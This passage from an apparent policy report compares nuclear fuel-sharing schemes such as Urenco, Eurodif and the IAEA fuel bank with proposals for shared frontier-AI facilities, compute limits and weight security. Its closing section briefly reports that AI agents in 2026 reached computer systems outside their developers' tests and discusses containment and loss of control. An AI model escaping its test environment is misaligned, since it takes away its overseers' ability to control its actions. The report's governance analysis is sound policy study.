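Distrust best explains the failure in 1946, together with an order of steps that would have exposed one side before the other. Economics doesn't explain it, because there was no civilian market for nuclear fuel and the two main governments were arguing about bombs.

Distrust explains much less about the 1970s. Some of the strongest resistance to American policy came from Western Europe and Japan, which relied on the United States for their defence. They objected because they had invested in plutonium programmes and expected to need the fuel.

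Unequal treatment blocks a scheme only when the disadvantaged states have to consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats buyers and sellers differently but needs only the sellers to agree, and Scheinman observed that it was the only initiative of the 1970s to become established. Equal rules do not guarantee consent either. The Baruch Plan would have bound every state, but the Soviet Union expected the rules to hurt it more than they would hurt the United States.

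Weak demand for plutonium seems to explain the failure of the regional reprocessing centres better than high cost does. Rauf suggests that sharing has worked less well in reprocessing than in enrichment partly because reprocessing is more expensive and complex, but high cost should have given countries more reason to share.

#### Proposals to store used fuel abroad

A group of proposals from the 1990s and early 2000s shows that demand alone is not enough. The US National Academies thought that an offer to take used fuel away could give countries a particularly strong reason to rely on foreign suppliers. Even so, according to the Tokyo review, none of the proposals succeeded:

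- **Marshall Islands.** The government offered to host a disposal site and use the income to clean up land contaminated by nuclear tests. The United States and other Pacific states opposed the plan, and it ended in 1999.
- **Western Australia.** Pangea Resources, a joint venture of British, Swiss and other partners, planned a disposal site without adequately informing the public. It gave up in 2000 after opposition from state and federal politicians.
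- **Russia.** In 2001 Russia changed its law so that it could import used fuel for storage or reprocessing. The United States would not let fuel of American origin go there, because it opposed reprocessing and Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme.

The American refusal was serious because the United States held consent rights over about 80 per cent of the world's used fuel. A shared service therefore needed a willing host and the original supplier's consent, as well as customers. The usual explanations for the earlier failures include neither the lack of a host nor the lack of consent, although a study of shared fuel storage from 1979 to 1982 had already stalled because nobody could identify a site.

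#### Trust or profit at Urenco

Urenco's partners were allies and also expected to make money, so either factor could explain its success. Eurochemic's members were on good terms too, but that did not keep the company going once France and West Germany saw a better business in national reprocessing and turned to it.

Profit therefore explains why Urenco started better than trust does. Trust probably explains why the partners gave each government a veto and were willing to put plants on one another's territory. Iran's experience with Eurodif shows what can happen without trust, since its commercial contract was of little use once relations with France had broken down.

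### What the survivors have in common

The joint companies that survived had few partners. Urenco had three, Eurodif five and the Angarsk centre four. Most of the partners were allies or, at Angarsk, former Soviet republics with existing ties to Russia's nuclear industry. They joined mainly for fuel, income or access to enrichment. Rauf notes that neither Urenco nor Eurodif was founded explicitly for non-proliferation, although Urenco's governments hoped that joint management would limit the spread of the technology.

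Most partners also gave up little. Urenco's members accepted joint control over exports but kept their own plants and, for many years, their own centrifuge designs. The Angarsk centre, in which few countries took shares, appears to have asked for more. Its 2008 terms required shareholders to forgo enrichment at home, although the Tokyo review notes that countries can receive fuel from its reserve without giving up the right to enrich.

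The IAEA fuel bank survived for different reasons. It is open to many countries and offers them no profit, but donors paid for it and users give up almost nothing. A scheme can apparently attract support either by being profitable for a few partners or by requiring very little from a large number of countries.

These ventures also mostly involved countries that least needed restraining. Britain and France already had the bomb, and most of their partners had American protection. West Germany was the main exception. Urenco may have helped restrain it, but West Germany's alliance and treaty commitments also gave it reasons not to build a bomb. Iran later caused the most concern of any partner, and its stake in Eurodif did not stop it from buying centrifuge designs elsewhere.

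Countries that joined one scheme could also keep sensitive plants of their own. Italy held about a quarter of Eurodif, but *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019) lists it as having its own pilot-scale enrichment or reprocessing until 1990. Eurodif's partners had made no general promise to stop such work.

### What statistical studies have found

The case studies cover only countries that governments tried to bring into a scheme. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a broader source, the Nuclear Latency dataset. ("Latency" here means having the means to make bomb material without having a bomb.) The dataset covers enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012, from laboratories to commercial plants. The original version lists 241 plants in 31 countries, and a later one, *nl_1.2_df*, lists 253.

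Twenty of the original 241 plants belonged to more than one country. Of those, 16 were in Europe or belonged to Urenco, so the world has very little experience with plants owned jointly by states that distrust one another.

The same data show the limits of sharing civilian plants. Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. Carlson (2021) writes that states seeking nuclear weapons have usually tried to develop enrichment or reprocessing in secret, though they can also do so openly within a civilian programme.

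Only 70 of the 241 plants had foreign help, but 27 of the 31 countries received it for at least one plant. This gives some support to export controls, since help may matter most when a country is starting out, but it does not show that those countries would have failed without it.

*Correlates of Sensitive Technologies* surveys the statistical research on proliferation, most of which has concentrated on nuclear weapons. McKinney, in an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, used the plant data to study which countries acquired enrichment or reprocessing between 1945 and 2000. She estimated how a country's characteristics changed its odds of getting its first laboratory or pilot plant in a given year. Her data had 5,840 observations for laboratories and 6,077 for pilot plants, each covering one country in one year.

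Countries with more military and industrial power were consistently more likely to acquire a plant. In one pair of her models, NPT members had about 60 per cent lower odds of acquiring a laboratory than otherwise similar non-members, and about 95 per cent lower odds of acquiring a pilot plant. Having a neighbour with nuclear weapons multiplied the odds of acquiring a laboratory by about 2.7. The estimated effect on pilot plants was smaller and could have been due to chance. A neighbour's enrichment or reprocessing plants had no clear effect.

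The result for the NPT probably overstates the treaty's effect, because countries that did not want a bomb were more willing to join. McKinney also warned that few countries had ever acquired such plants, and that her models lacked a good measure of energy needs. The models also left out fuel guarantees and shares in joint plants, so they do not test whether a multilateral arrangement changes a government's decision. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Causes of Nuclear Latency*, combined statistics with 22 case studies of governments' motives, which is a better way to learn whether fuel supply mattered to them.

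If the result for nuclear-armed neighbours holds up, it weakens the case for fuel guarantees, because they do nothing to reduce a government's fear of its neighbour.

### Judging a proposal in advance

It is hard to isolate why proposals failed or survived, because there are only about ten cases and several causes acted on most of them. Nor can anyone test how the 1970s would have gone with a plutonium store in place. The number of countries with working sensitive plants stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2012, although almost every sharing proposal failed. The NPT, export controls and the slowdown in nuclear power all arrived in the same decade, and their effects cannot be separated with the available data, so the steady number of countries does not show that sharing was unnecessary.

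The cases can still help to identify weak proposals. *The Contribution of Multilateral Nuclear Approaches to the Sustainability of Nuclear Energy* lists twelve features of a good scheme, but the list would be hard to satisfy. It calls for treating countries with and without sensitive technology equally, but also for limiting access to the technology to countries that already have it. It suggests that a host should have easy access to ports, which landlocked Kazakhstan lacks, although the paper does not require a host to meet every criterion.

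A shorter set of questions would have caught most of the failures:

- **Would the partners want the scheme if nobody feared a bomb?** Urenco's did. Most countries had little use for a regional reprocessing centre once uranium was plentiful.
- **Would anyone have to stop something it was already doing?** The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its bomb programme, and Iran its enrichment.
- **Would the scheme survive a bad forecast?** The IAEA's group warned against relying too much on growth in nuclear power. Italy's unwanted share of Eurodif shows why.
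- **Is there a host, and does anyone outside the scheme have a veto?** The used-fuel proposals failed on these points.
- **Would the country that worries the others join?** If not, the scheme may be a good business but will do little to prevent a bomb.

A proposal can do better on most of these questions by starting with friendly countries and asking little of them. But it is then less likely to include the country that worries the others, or to restrain that country if it joins. Offering such a country more fuel or money may not solve the problem, since the IAEA's group doubted that even a very lucrative shared plant would necessarily dissuade a government determined to get the bomb.

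## Designing a shared facility for dangerous AI

Since 2023 several groups have proposed shared facilities for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Developers train such a system by using thousands of specialised chips to process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the model weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The chips and computing time, known as compute, are a major expense, and training costs the same however many people later use the result. States could therefore save money by training a system together, as they did by sharing enrichment plants. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, but cautioned that the method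 behind these figures has significant limitations.

States that treated frontier AI like enrichment could pool the chips, the weights, the people who know how to train a model, or only the model's output.

### One laboratory for the world, or none

The most ambitious idea would give one international laboratory the sole right to build the most advanced systems, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have had the sole right to enrich uranium. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a joint global project in 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries without their own. They compared the Collaborative to the Authority and the IAEA fuel bank, which are very different models.

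*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how states might end a halt to frontier development, describes a newer version of the idea. States could set up one global project and keep everyone else under the original restrictions. The study notes that this project could become powerful relative to any single member state. Governments might therefore never create it, and a halt that depended on it might never end.

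Calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI" have similar aims. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) proposes a global federal organization to manage AI's risks and share its benefits. Governments would write its treaty at an assembly modelled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, with extra weight for the United States, China and other powerful states. Guerreschi argued that the United States and China could not write the treaty alone, because other countries would refuse strict rules they had not helped to shape. By early 2026 he had decided that "it is all in the hands of two men", Presidents Trump and Xi, and was trying to reach Trump through his advisers. Neither appeal specifies the penalties or the order of steps, two of the issues that divided governments in 1946.

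In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping frontier AI development instead of pooling it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and fear that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their November 2025 draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total and supervise training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone with more than 16 top-level chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

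The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took about 240 times as much compute. The draft mentions a joint project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make such systems safe. They concede that their plan leaves existing chips in place, so a state that broke the agreement might move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could lengthen that breakout time to a decade or more.

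### European and middle-power plans

The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. In 2023 Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model for a joint safety project, which would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might struggle to get access to the models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies building them.

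More recent plans would have the laboratory develop its own models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution controlled by its member countries. Members of the European Economic Area would join first, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise on its mission and on when to enlarge or release its models. Different levels of membership would protect sensitive technology. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* puts the compute budget at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

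Abecassis and colleagues address a wider group of mid-sized states, which they call "AI bridge powers". By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff to a few core facilities and could receive licensing rights in proportion. Their memo calls for quick decisions and independent management but sets no voting rule. They also acknowledge that most of the chips would come from American companies. The partnership would thus depend on a government outside it, a weakness that contributed to the failure of the earlier plans for storing used nuclear fuel.

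### Coalitions led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), written in September 2024, proposed a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies. Belfield thought CERN was a poor model because it does little work of military value and can therefore admit rival states. He preferred the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access according to their contribution.

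Belfield considered decisions by consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding. He expected the United States to reject all three, since each could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. He thought it more likely that the United States would consult its partners and then decide itself. The partners could object or leave, and their departure would hurt because Dutch and East Asian companies dominate important steps in making advanced chips.

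William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, is more specific, though he calls it tentative. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after a satellite consortium that grew out of an American plan of the 1960s. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need its permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the draft halt.

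The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other founders would share 15 per cent, and all countries that keep the rules would share 10 per cent. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though companies would get no vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty does not include this condition.

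Without that condition, the United States might also control major decisions. Before anyone bought the last 23 per cent of the shares, it would have 52 of the 77 allotted, or 67.5 per cent. If only those shares counted, it could reach two-thirds by itself. The same could happen if companies bought nearly all the remaining shares, since company-owned shares would carry no votes.

| Question | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge-power partnership | Halt |
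|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do states pool? | Money, chips and expertise | Money and frontier training | Compute, staff and data | Nothing; they restrict training and research |
| Who owns it? | Governments and companies | The project owns the models; members own shares | Founders would decide | No joint owner |
| Who hosts it? | The United States, perhaps with linked sites elsewhere | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A few members, with linked data centres | Members keep chips at monitored sites |
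| Who votes? | The United States decides after consulting | Governments, by shareholding | No rule set | A council, at first the United States and China |
| Who gets the output? | The United States first, then allies | Members share profits; other countries in good standing get limited access | Members, under licence | Existing AI stays in use |
| What do members give up? | Much of the control over joint work | Frontier training without permission | Money or other contributions | Training above the limit and some research |
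| What happens to a defector? | It may lose access to advanced chips | It loses AI-related trade | No penalty set | Sanctions, then stronger measures |

### The same facility on Urenco's terms and on Eurodif's

Suppose three of the founding countries in MacAskill's plan build a facility together. The United States hosts it, the Netherlands supplies engineers and chipmaking machines, and New Zealand mainly contributes money.

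If the facility followed Urenco's terms, engineers from all three countries would train the model together, and each government would keep a copy of the weights. Because everyone could see what the model was learning to do, a partner would have a good chance of noticing if the host trained it for a forbidden purpose. But any partner that withdrew would keep a working model and its staff's knowledge of how to build it. The others could ask for a clause like the one in the Treaty of Almelo that keeps the secrecy rules in force after a withdrawal, but they would still have to trust the departing government to obey it.

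Under an arrangement like Eurodif's, only American staff would train the model and hold the weights. The Netherlands and New Zealand would send it questions over a network and receive answers. They would learn little that could help them build their own model, but they could not tell whether the United States had trained this one to favour American interests. Independent inspectors could reduce that problem if the United States let them examine the training.

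| Who leaves | Technology shared, as at Urenco | Output only, as at Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It keeps the facility and can train a successor. The others keep their copies and know-how. | It keeps everything, and the others lose the service at once. |
| Netherlands | It can run its copy on its own or rented chips. It needs a large cluster to train a successor. | It keeps only the answers it has received. It can still stop selling chipmaking machines. |
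| New Zealand | It can run its copy but probably cannot afford a successor. | It loses the service and can only try to recover its investment. |

The host has the best position under both sets of terms, but if the host left, the others would be hurt much less if the technology had been shared. Their copies would lose value as newer models appeared, so they would have a few years at most to find another partner. Under output-only terms, Dutch pressure would also take effect slowly, because stopping sales of chipmaking machines would not switch off chips the United States already had.

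Forethought suggests a middle course in which the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and unlock them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. A partner that left could not take a usable model with it, and a host that seized a data centre might find it disabled.

Dividing the weights protects a stored copy better than one in daily use, because the project has to unlock them in some form to run the model. A kill switch that any one founder could use alone would also give each founder a veto over the whole project, which the voting rules do not. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after all parties had approved it, but engineers have yet to develop and test such features for the most advanced chips.

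*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that investors around the world own shares in a company developing AGI. The company would obey the laws of its host state, which could block a product or shut down development. To discourage the host from seizing the company, its founders would use the same legal devices as multinational corporations. Those would help only if the host respected the courts, and even then shareholders might not get what the company made, as happened to Iran with Eurodif.

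### Objections and replies

**Concentrated power.** A monopoly on the most capable AI could let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. Forethought lists this among its main worries but argues that several democracies would restrain one another better than a purely American project would restrain itself. Belfield adds that allies and investors would demand information before paying, whereas the US government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. Scher and colleagues, responding to a similar objection to their proposed halt, say that if AI development continues on its current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

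The replies make a good case for shared control over sole control. They are less convincing about whether allies would use their powers. Belfield notes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence, and a government in that position might hesitate to switch off an American data centre.

A single project's model weights would be a prime target for theft, and more partners would mean more people who could leak them. The Khan leak from Urenco is a precedent. Belfield replies that the United States already shares secrets with close allies and that its security agencies could protect the site. He cites a five-level security scale from the research group RAND, on which no AI company had reached the third level when he wrote. The highest two levels, needed against hostile states, could require staff to accept intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless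 rooms. He concedes that this would slow research and make recruitment harder.

Government security would probably be better than what the companies had in 2024. But, as Forethought acknowledges, it would not make the project safer than a national one with the same guards and fewer partners.

MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would also give the project a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that trying to reach AGI first risks being overtaken, provoking a war or losing control of the technology. The paper is about a national race, but a coalition without China could create the same risks.

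Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten rivals less, because it would be hard to get so many governments and companies to plan a surprise attack in secret. The project could also share parts of its risk assessments with rivals. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would own about 24 per cent of the total, normally too little to block a major decision. The Soviet Union refused a similar position in 1946.

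Forethought admits that its choice of founders, which excludes poorer states, is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible one. In compensation, countries that kept the rules would receive limited access to the models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the reserved 10 per cent of shares, half divided equally and half by population.

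That would give them money but little say. If all the world's countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent from the equal half. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would have a little over 0.9 per cent in total. A government needs more than 1 per cent to sit on the board, so no country would get a seat through the reserved shares alone. The Frontier AI Collaborative, proposed in 2023, put poorer countries first, but Ho and colleagues doubted that it could safely distribute systems with dangerous uses, or that countries without the infrastructure and training to use them would benefit much.

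### How far governments had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 governments had paid for national and European computing centres but had not created a shared facility like those proposed. The European Union came closest. Its AI Continent Action Plan announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Centre for Future Generations thought could become the research part of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it well. The EU was also funding public supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany with 24,000 chips, and planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

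Holger Hoos, who also worked on that memo, and Morten Irgens argued that the EU's initiatives fell short of a real CERN for AI. They wanted governments to found a research centre by treaty, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*.

Official proposals in the United States favored a national effort. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. They did not think China was yet bent on racing to superintelligence. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

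Governments had gone further in restricting supplies. By 2023, when Ho and colleagues wrote, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they did not need the buyer's consent.

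## Testing the comparison between nuclear fuel and AI

The proposals for shared AI facilities borrow heavily from nuclear history, so their value depends partly on how closely frontier AI resembles the nuclear fuel cycle. Zaidi and Dafoe examined this question in 2021 for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, looking for lessons about powerful new technologies in the American and Soviet debates of 1944 to 1951. They relied mainly on historians' work, which covers the American side far better than the Soviet side.

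They treated the whole period as a single case. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put less weight on the failure than on how officials formed beliefs, reacted to news and chose strategies.

They found it remarkable that plans as radical as the Baruch Plan became official policy. This was possible because the bomb was extremely disruptive and the war had left a sense that ordinary politics had failed. But the support was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, only wanted a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States, and they lost interest when the Soviet Union refused it.

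Policymaking was also muddled. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union must not learn, although scientists kept explaining that a bomb depended on industry and expertise. Groves encouraged the belief in a secret but also supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

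Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved international control. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have struck the Soviet Union as a threat to its existence. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have led to agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

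They also listed ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Companies develop most AI, its dangers are harder to see, and its development is harder for governments to verify. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after a first strike, but they saw no such plateau for AI. They thought the great powers of 2021 were less at odds than those of 1946. That difference has since shrunk, as the United States has restricted chip sales to China and American politicians have come to describe AI as a race.

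### The dispute over the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on international law, calls the limits of the analogy obvious, because nuclear energy consists of well-defined techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials.

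Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ. In her view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and helps identify approaches that will not work, including nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

This defence is reasonable, but it would justify almost any comparison, since people can learn something even from one that fails. The review also included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, which favoured authors who already found the comparison useful. Its conclusions are better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of whether it is sound.

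Even people who accept the comparison draw different lessons from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, revive the idea of international control on the scale proposed in 1946. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly, but is unsure which lessons matter most. Testing the features of each technology separately is more useful than accepting or rejecting the analogy as a whole.

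### Chips and data centres as a chokepoint

Uranium and enrichment plants gave the planners of 1946 something physical to control. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes intervening where companies make and distribute chips and where customers use them.

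The largest data centres are also conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a $500 billion American project across seven sites that should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. That is three times the power the IAEA's experts gave for a gaseous diffusion complex producing ten million SWU a year. Individual chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive.

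Nuclear history gives mixed support to this approach. The United States secretly tried to monopolize the world's high-grade uranium, and Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit its poorer ore quickly. The Soviet test in 1949 showed that the shortage had delayed the Soviet programme much less than he expected. Controls on an input can fail because a rival finds another source or manages with less, and both could happen with chips.

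Visible plants are also easier to attack. In 1946 Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would locate targets for a preventive strike, since several American generals later argued for one. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. But developers often announce where they are building large data centres, so a survey of sites would reveal less than the one the Baruch Plan demanded of the Soviet Union. Information about what happens inside the data centres would be much more sensitive.

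### How quickly a compute limit becomes outdated

Several proposals would restrict training above a fixed amount of compute. Such a limit becomes less effective as better algorithms and data reduce the compute a capability requires. Suppose states ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP because a certain dangerous capability takes that much today. After three years, the limit will be 27 times too high if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 216 times too high if it falls sixfold a year.

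Both rates come from studies compared in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter article that gives its writer's own views. The writer's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | How far too high the limit is after three years | Compute then needed for the capability |
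|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the writer's range | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3-fold | Central estimate of a 2024 study | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6-fold | Main estimate of a 2025 study | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10-fold | The writer's best guess | 1,000 times | 10²² FLOP |
| 50-fold | High end of the writer's range | 125,000 times | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

At the tenfold rate, the computing power needed to train the capability would fall within three years to the threshold below which the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave training unsupervised.

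Other estimates vary as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates close to threefold or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure by subjectively weighting results at different capability levels.

The data behind all these estimates are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most tests soon become too easy for new models, so researchers can't follow a trend for long. Some trend lines rest on very few models, and one of these implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. The estimates also capture little of the improvement developers make after the main training run. The Epoch AI writer accepts that one of their own papers may have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine.

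The table may also exaggerate how fast a limit would become outdated under a treaty. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so developers restricted to small runs might benefit less. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A limit on compute might slow such advances, although others could copy them once they were made.

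Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that innovation would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and want regulators to be able to revise it quickly. The European Commission can already change the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without Parliament's full approval. To keep a limit within a factor of two of its intended level, regulators would have to lower it about every eight months at the threefold rate, and every three or four months at the tenfold rate. That may be possible within one jurisdiction, but rival governments would probably find it much harder, since each revision could hurt one of them more than the others.

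#### The comparison with centrifuges

Centrifuges made enrichment plants easier to hide but did not reduce the separative work needed for a bomb, so limits on the quantity and enrichment level of uranium remained meaningful.

Better AI software, by contrast, reduces the amount of computing needed, and better chips can do that computing in less space. AI also advances faster. Almost 25 years passed between the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Treaty of Almelo on centrifuges, whereas a compute limit could become badly outdated before governments had finished ratifying it.

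### What copying changes

Inspectors may notice a theft of enriched uranium from the shortfall in the operator's accounts, but copying model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues regard the release of trained weights as a danger without a direct nuclear parallel, and one that could undermine controls on chips.

The closest nuclear precedent for the theft of model weights is Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, but his customers still had to build the machines. Someone with stolen weights and suitable chips could start using the model almost immediately. Keeping training methods secret would therefore give little protection if rivals obtained the weights.

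Other developers may also catch up without stealing anything. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months by October 2026. Public tests may understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, which would make a four-month lag closer to eight.

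These figures come from a market in which some developers publish their weights, so they do not show how fast a capability would spread if one facility had a monopoly and kept its methods secret. But they suggest that restricting the most advanced developers would gain only a few months unless the rules also covered those just behind them.

Sharing only a model's output, on Eurodif's terms, also gives incomplete protection, because a customer can use one model's answers to help train another. In an early example of this technique, known as distillation, researchers preserved 97 per cent of a language model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. That was a small model, and the Epoch AI writer thinks the method probably matters less for the most advanced models. A shared facility could limit each member's queries, but this would make the service less useful.

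Supply is easier to guarantee for AI because model weights can be copied. The IAEA's fuel bank can fill one large reactor once, but a bank of model weights could serve every member at the same time, if they had the chips to run the model. The host also could not take back copies that members already held. Members would therefore be much less exposed to an unreliable supplier than they are with nuclear fuel, but it would be much harder to restrain what they did with the model.

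### The line between safe and dangerous use

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can take samples to check whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the permitted level. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and "frequently off target".

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to limit compute because capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use broad tests only to decide when to adjust the limit. But compute measures what went into a model rather than what it can do. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and a 2023 study cited by the Epoch AI writer found that individual techniques for doing so usually brought gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. A model just below the limit might therefore need little extra work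 to become dangerous, much as reactor fuel has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could enforce any such line. Baker argued in 2023 that governments might make the task no harder than those they had handled in nuclear arms control, if they concentrated on chips and developed the inspection methods in time. Other authors in Hatz's review were more doubtful, because AI software changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Baker's case is stronger for counting chips and large training runs than for judging what a finished model can do.

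An inspector with full access to an AI model might be able to copy it, whereas measuring uranium does not give an inspector the ability to make it. The conflict between transparency and security that Zaidi and Dafoe found in the 1946 negotiations over nuclear control could therefore be more severe for AI, unless engineers develop ways to check a training run without exposing the model's weights.

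The view of the 1946 consultants that an authority must be able to keep redrawing the line applies even more strongly to AI.

### Companies as owners

The American government owned the enrichment plants it offered to hand over in 1946. Frontier AI belongs mainly to companies, so a government that promised to pool it would first have to persuade them, buy them out or compel them. Any of these could be expensive. Anthropic, an American AI company, was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

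Many authors in Hatz's review consider private ownership a serious obstacle to copying nuclear institutions, but governments would have few owners to deal with. Five companies that run very large data centres owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute in April 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. That still seems right for developers who follow the leaders, but not at the frontier, where few companies could match Anthropic's spending.

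Private ownership also complicates the lesson that profit helps joint plants survive. The leading AI companies can already raise billions and sell their services around the world, so they have less reason to accept foreign governments as partners. Companies and countries that cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone have a stronger commercial reason to join.

### When the pooled system can act

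Uranium does nothing unless people use it, whereas in 2026 AI agents reached computer systems outside the tests their developers were running. A shared AI facility would therefore have to contain its own systems, as well as keep out thieves and prevent the host from seizing it. Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because bombs and power plants do not adapt. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the only danger of an AI race without precedent in earlier arms races.

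This weakens the case for spreading plants among rival countries, as the 1946 plan proposed. Each additional AI site would be another place where containment could fail, while a single site would give its host more power. Spreading sites therefore protects better against a dishonest host than against an AI system that nobody controls.

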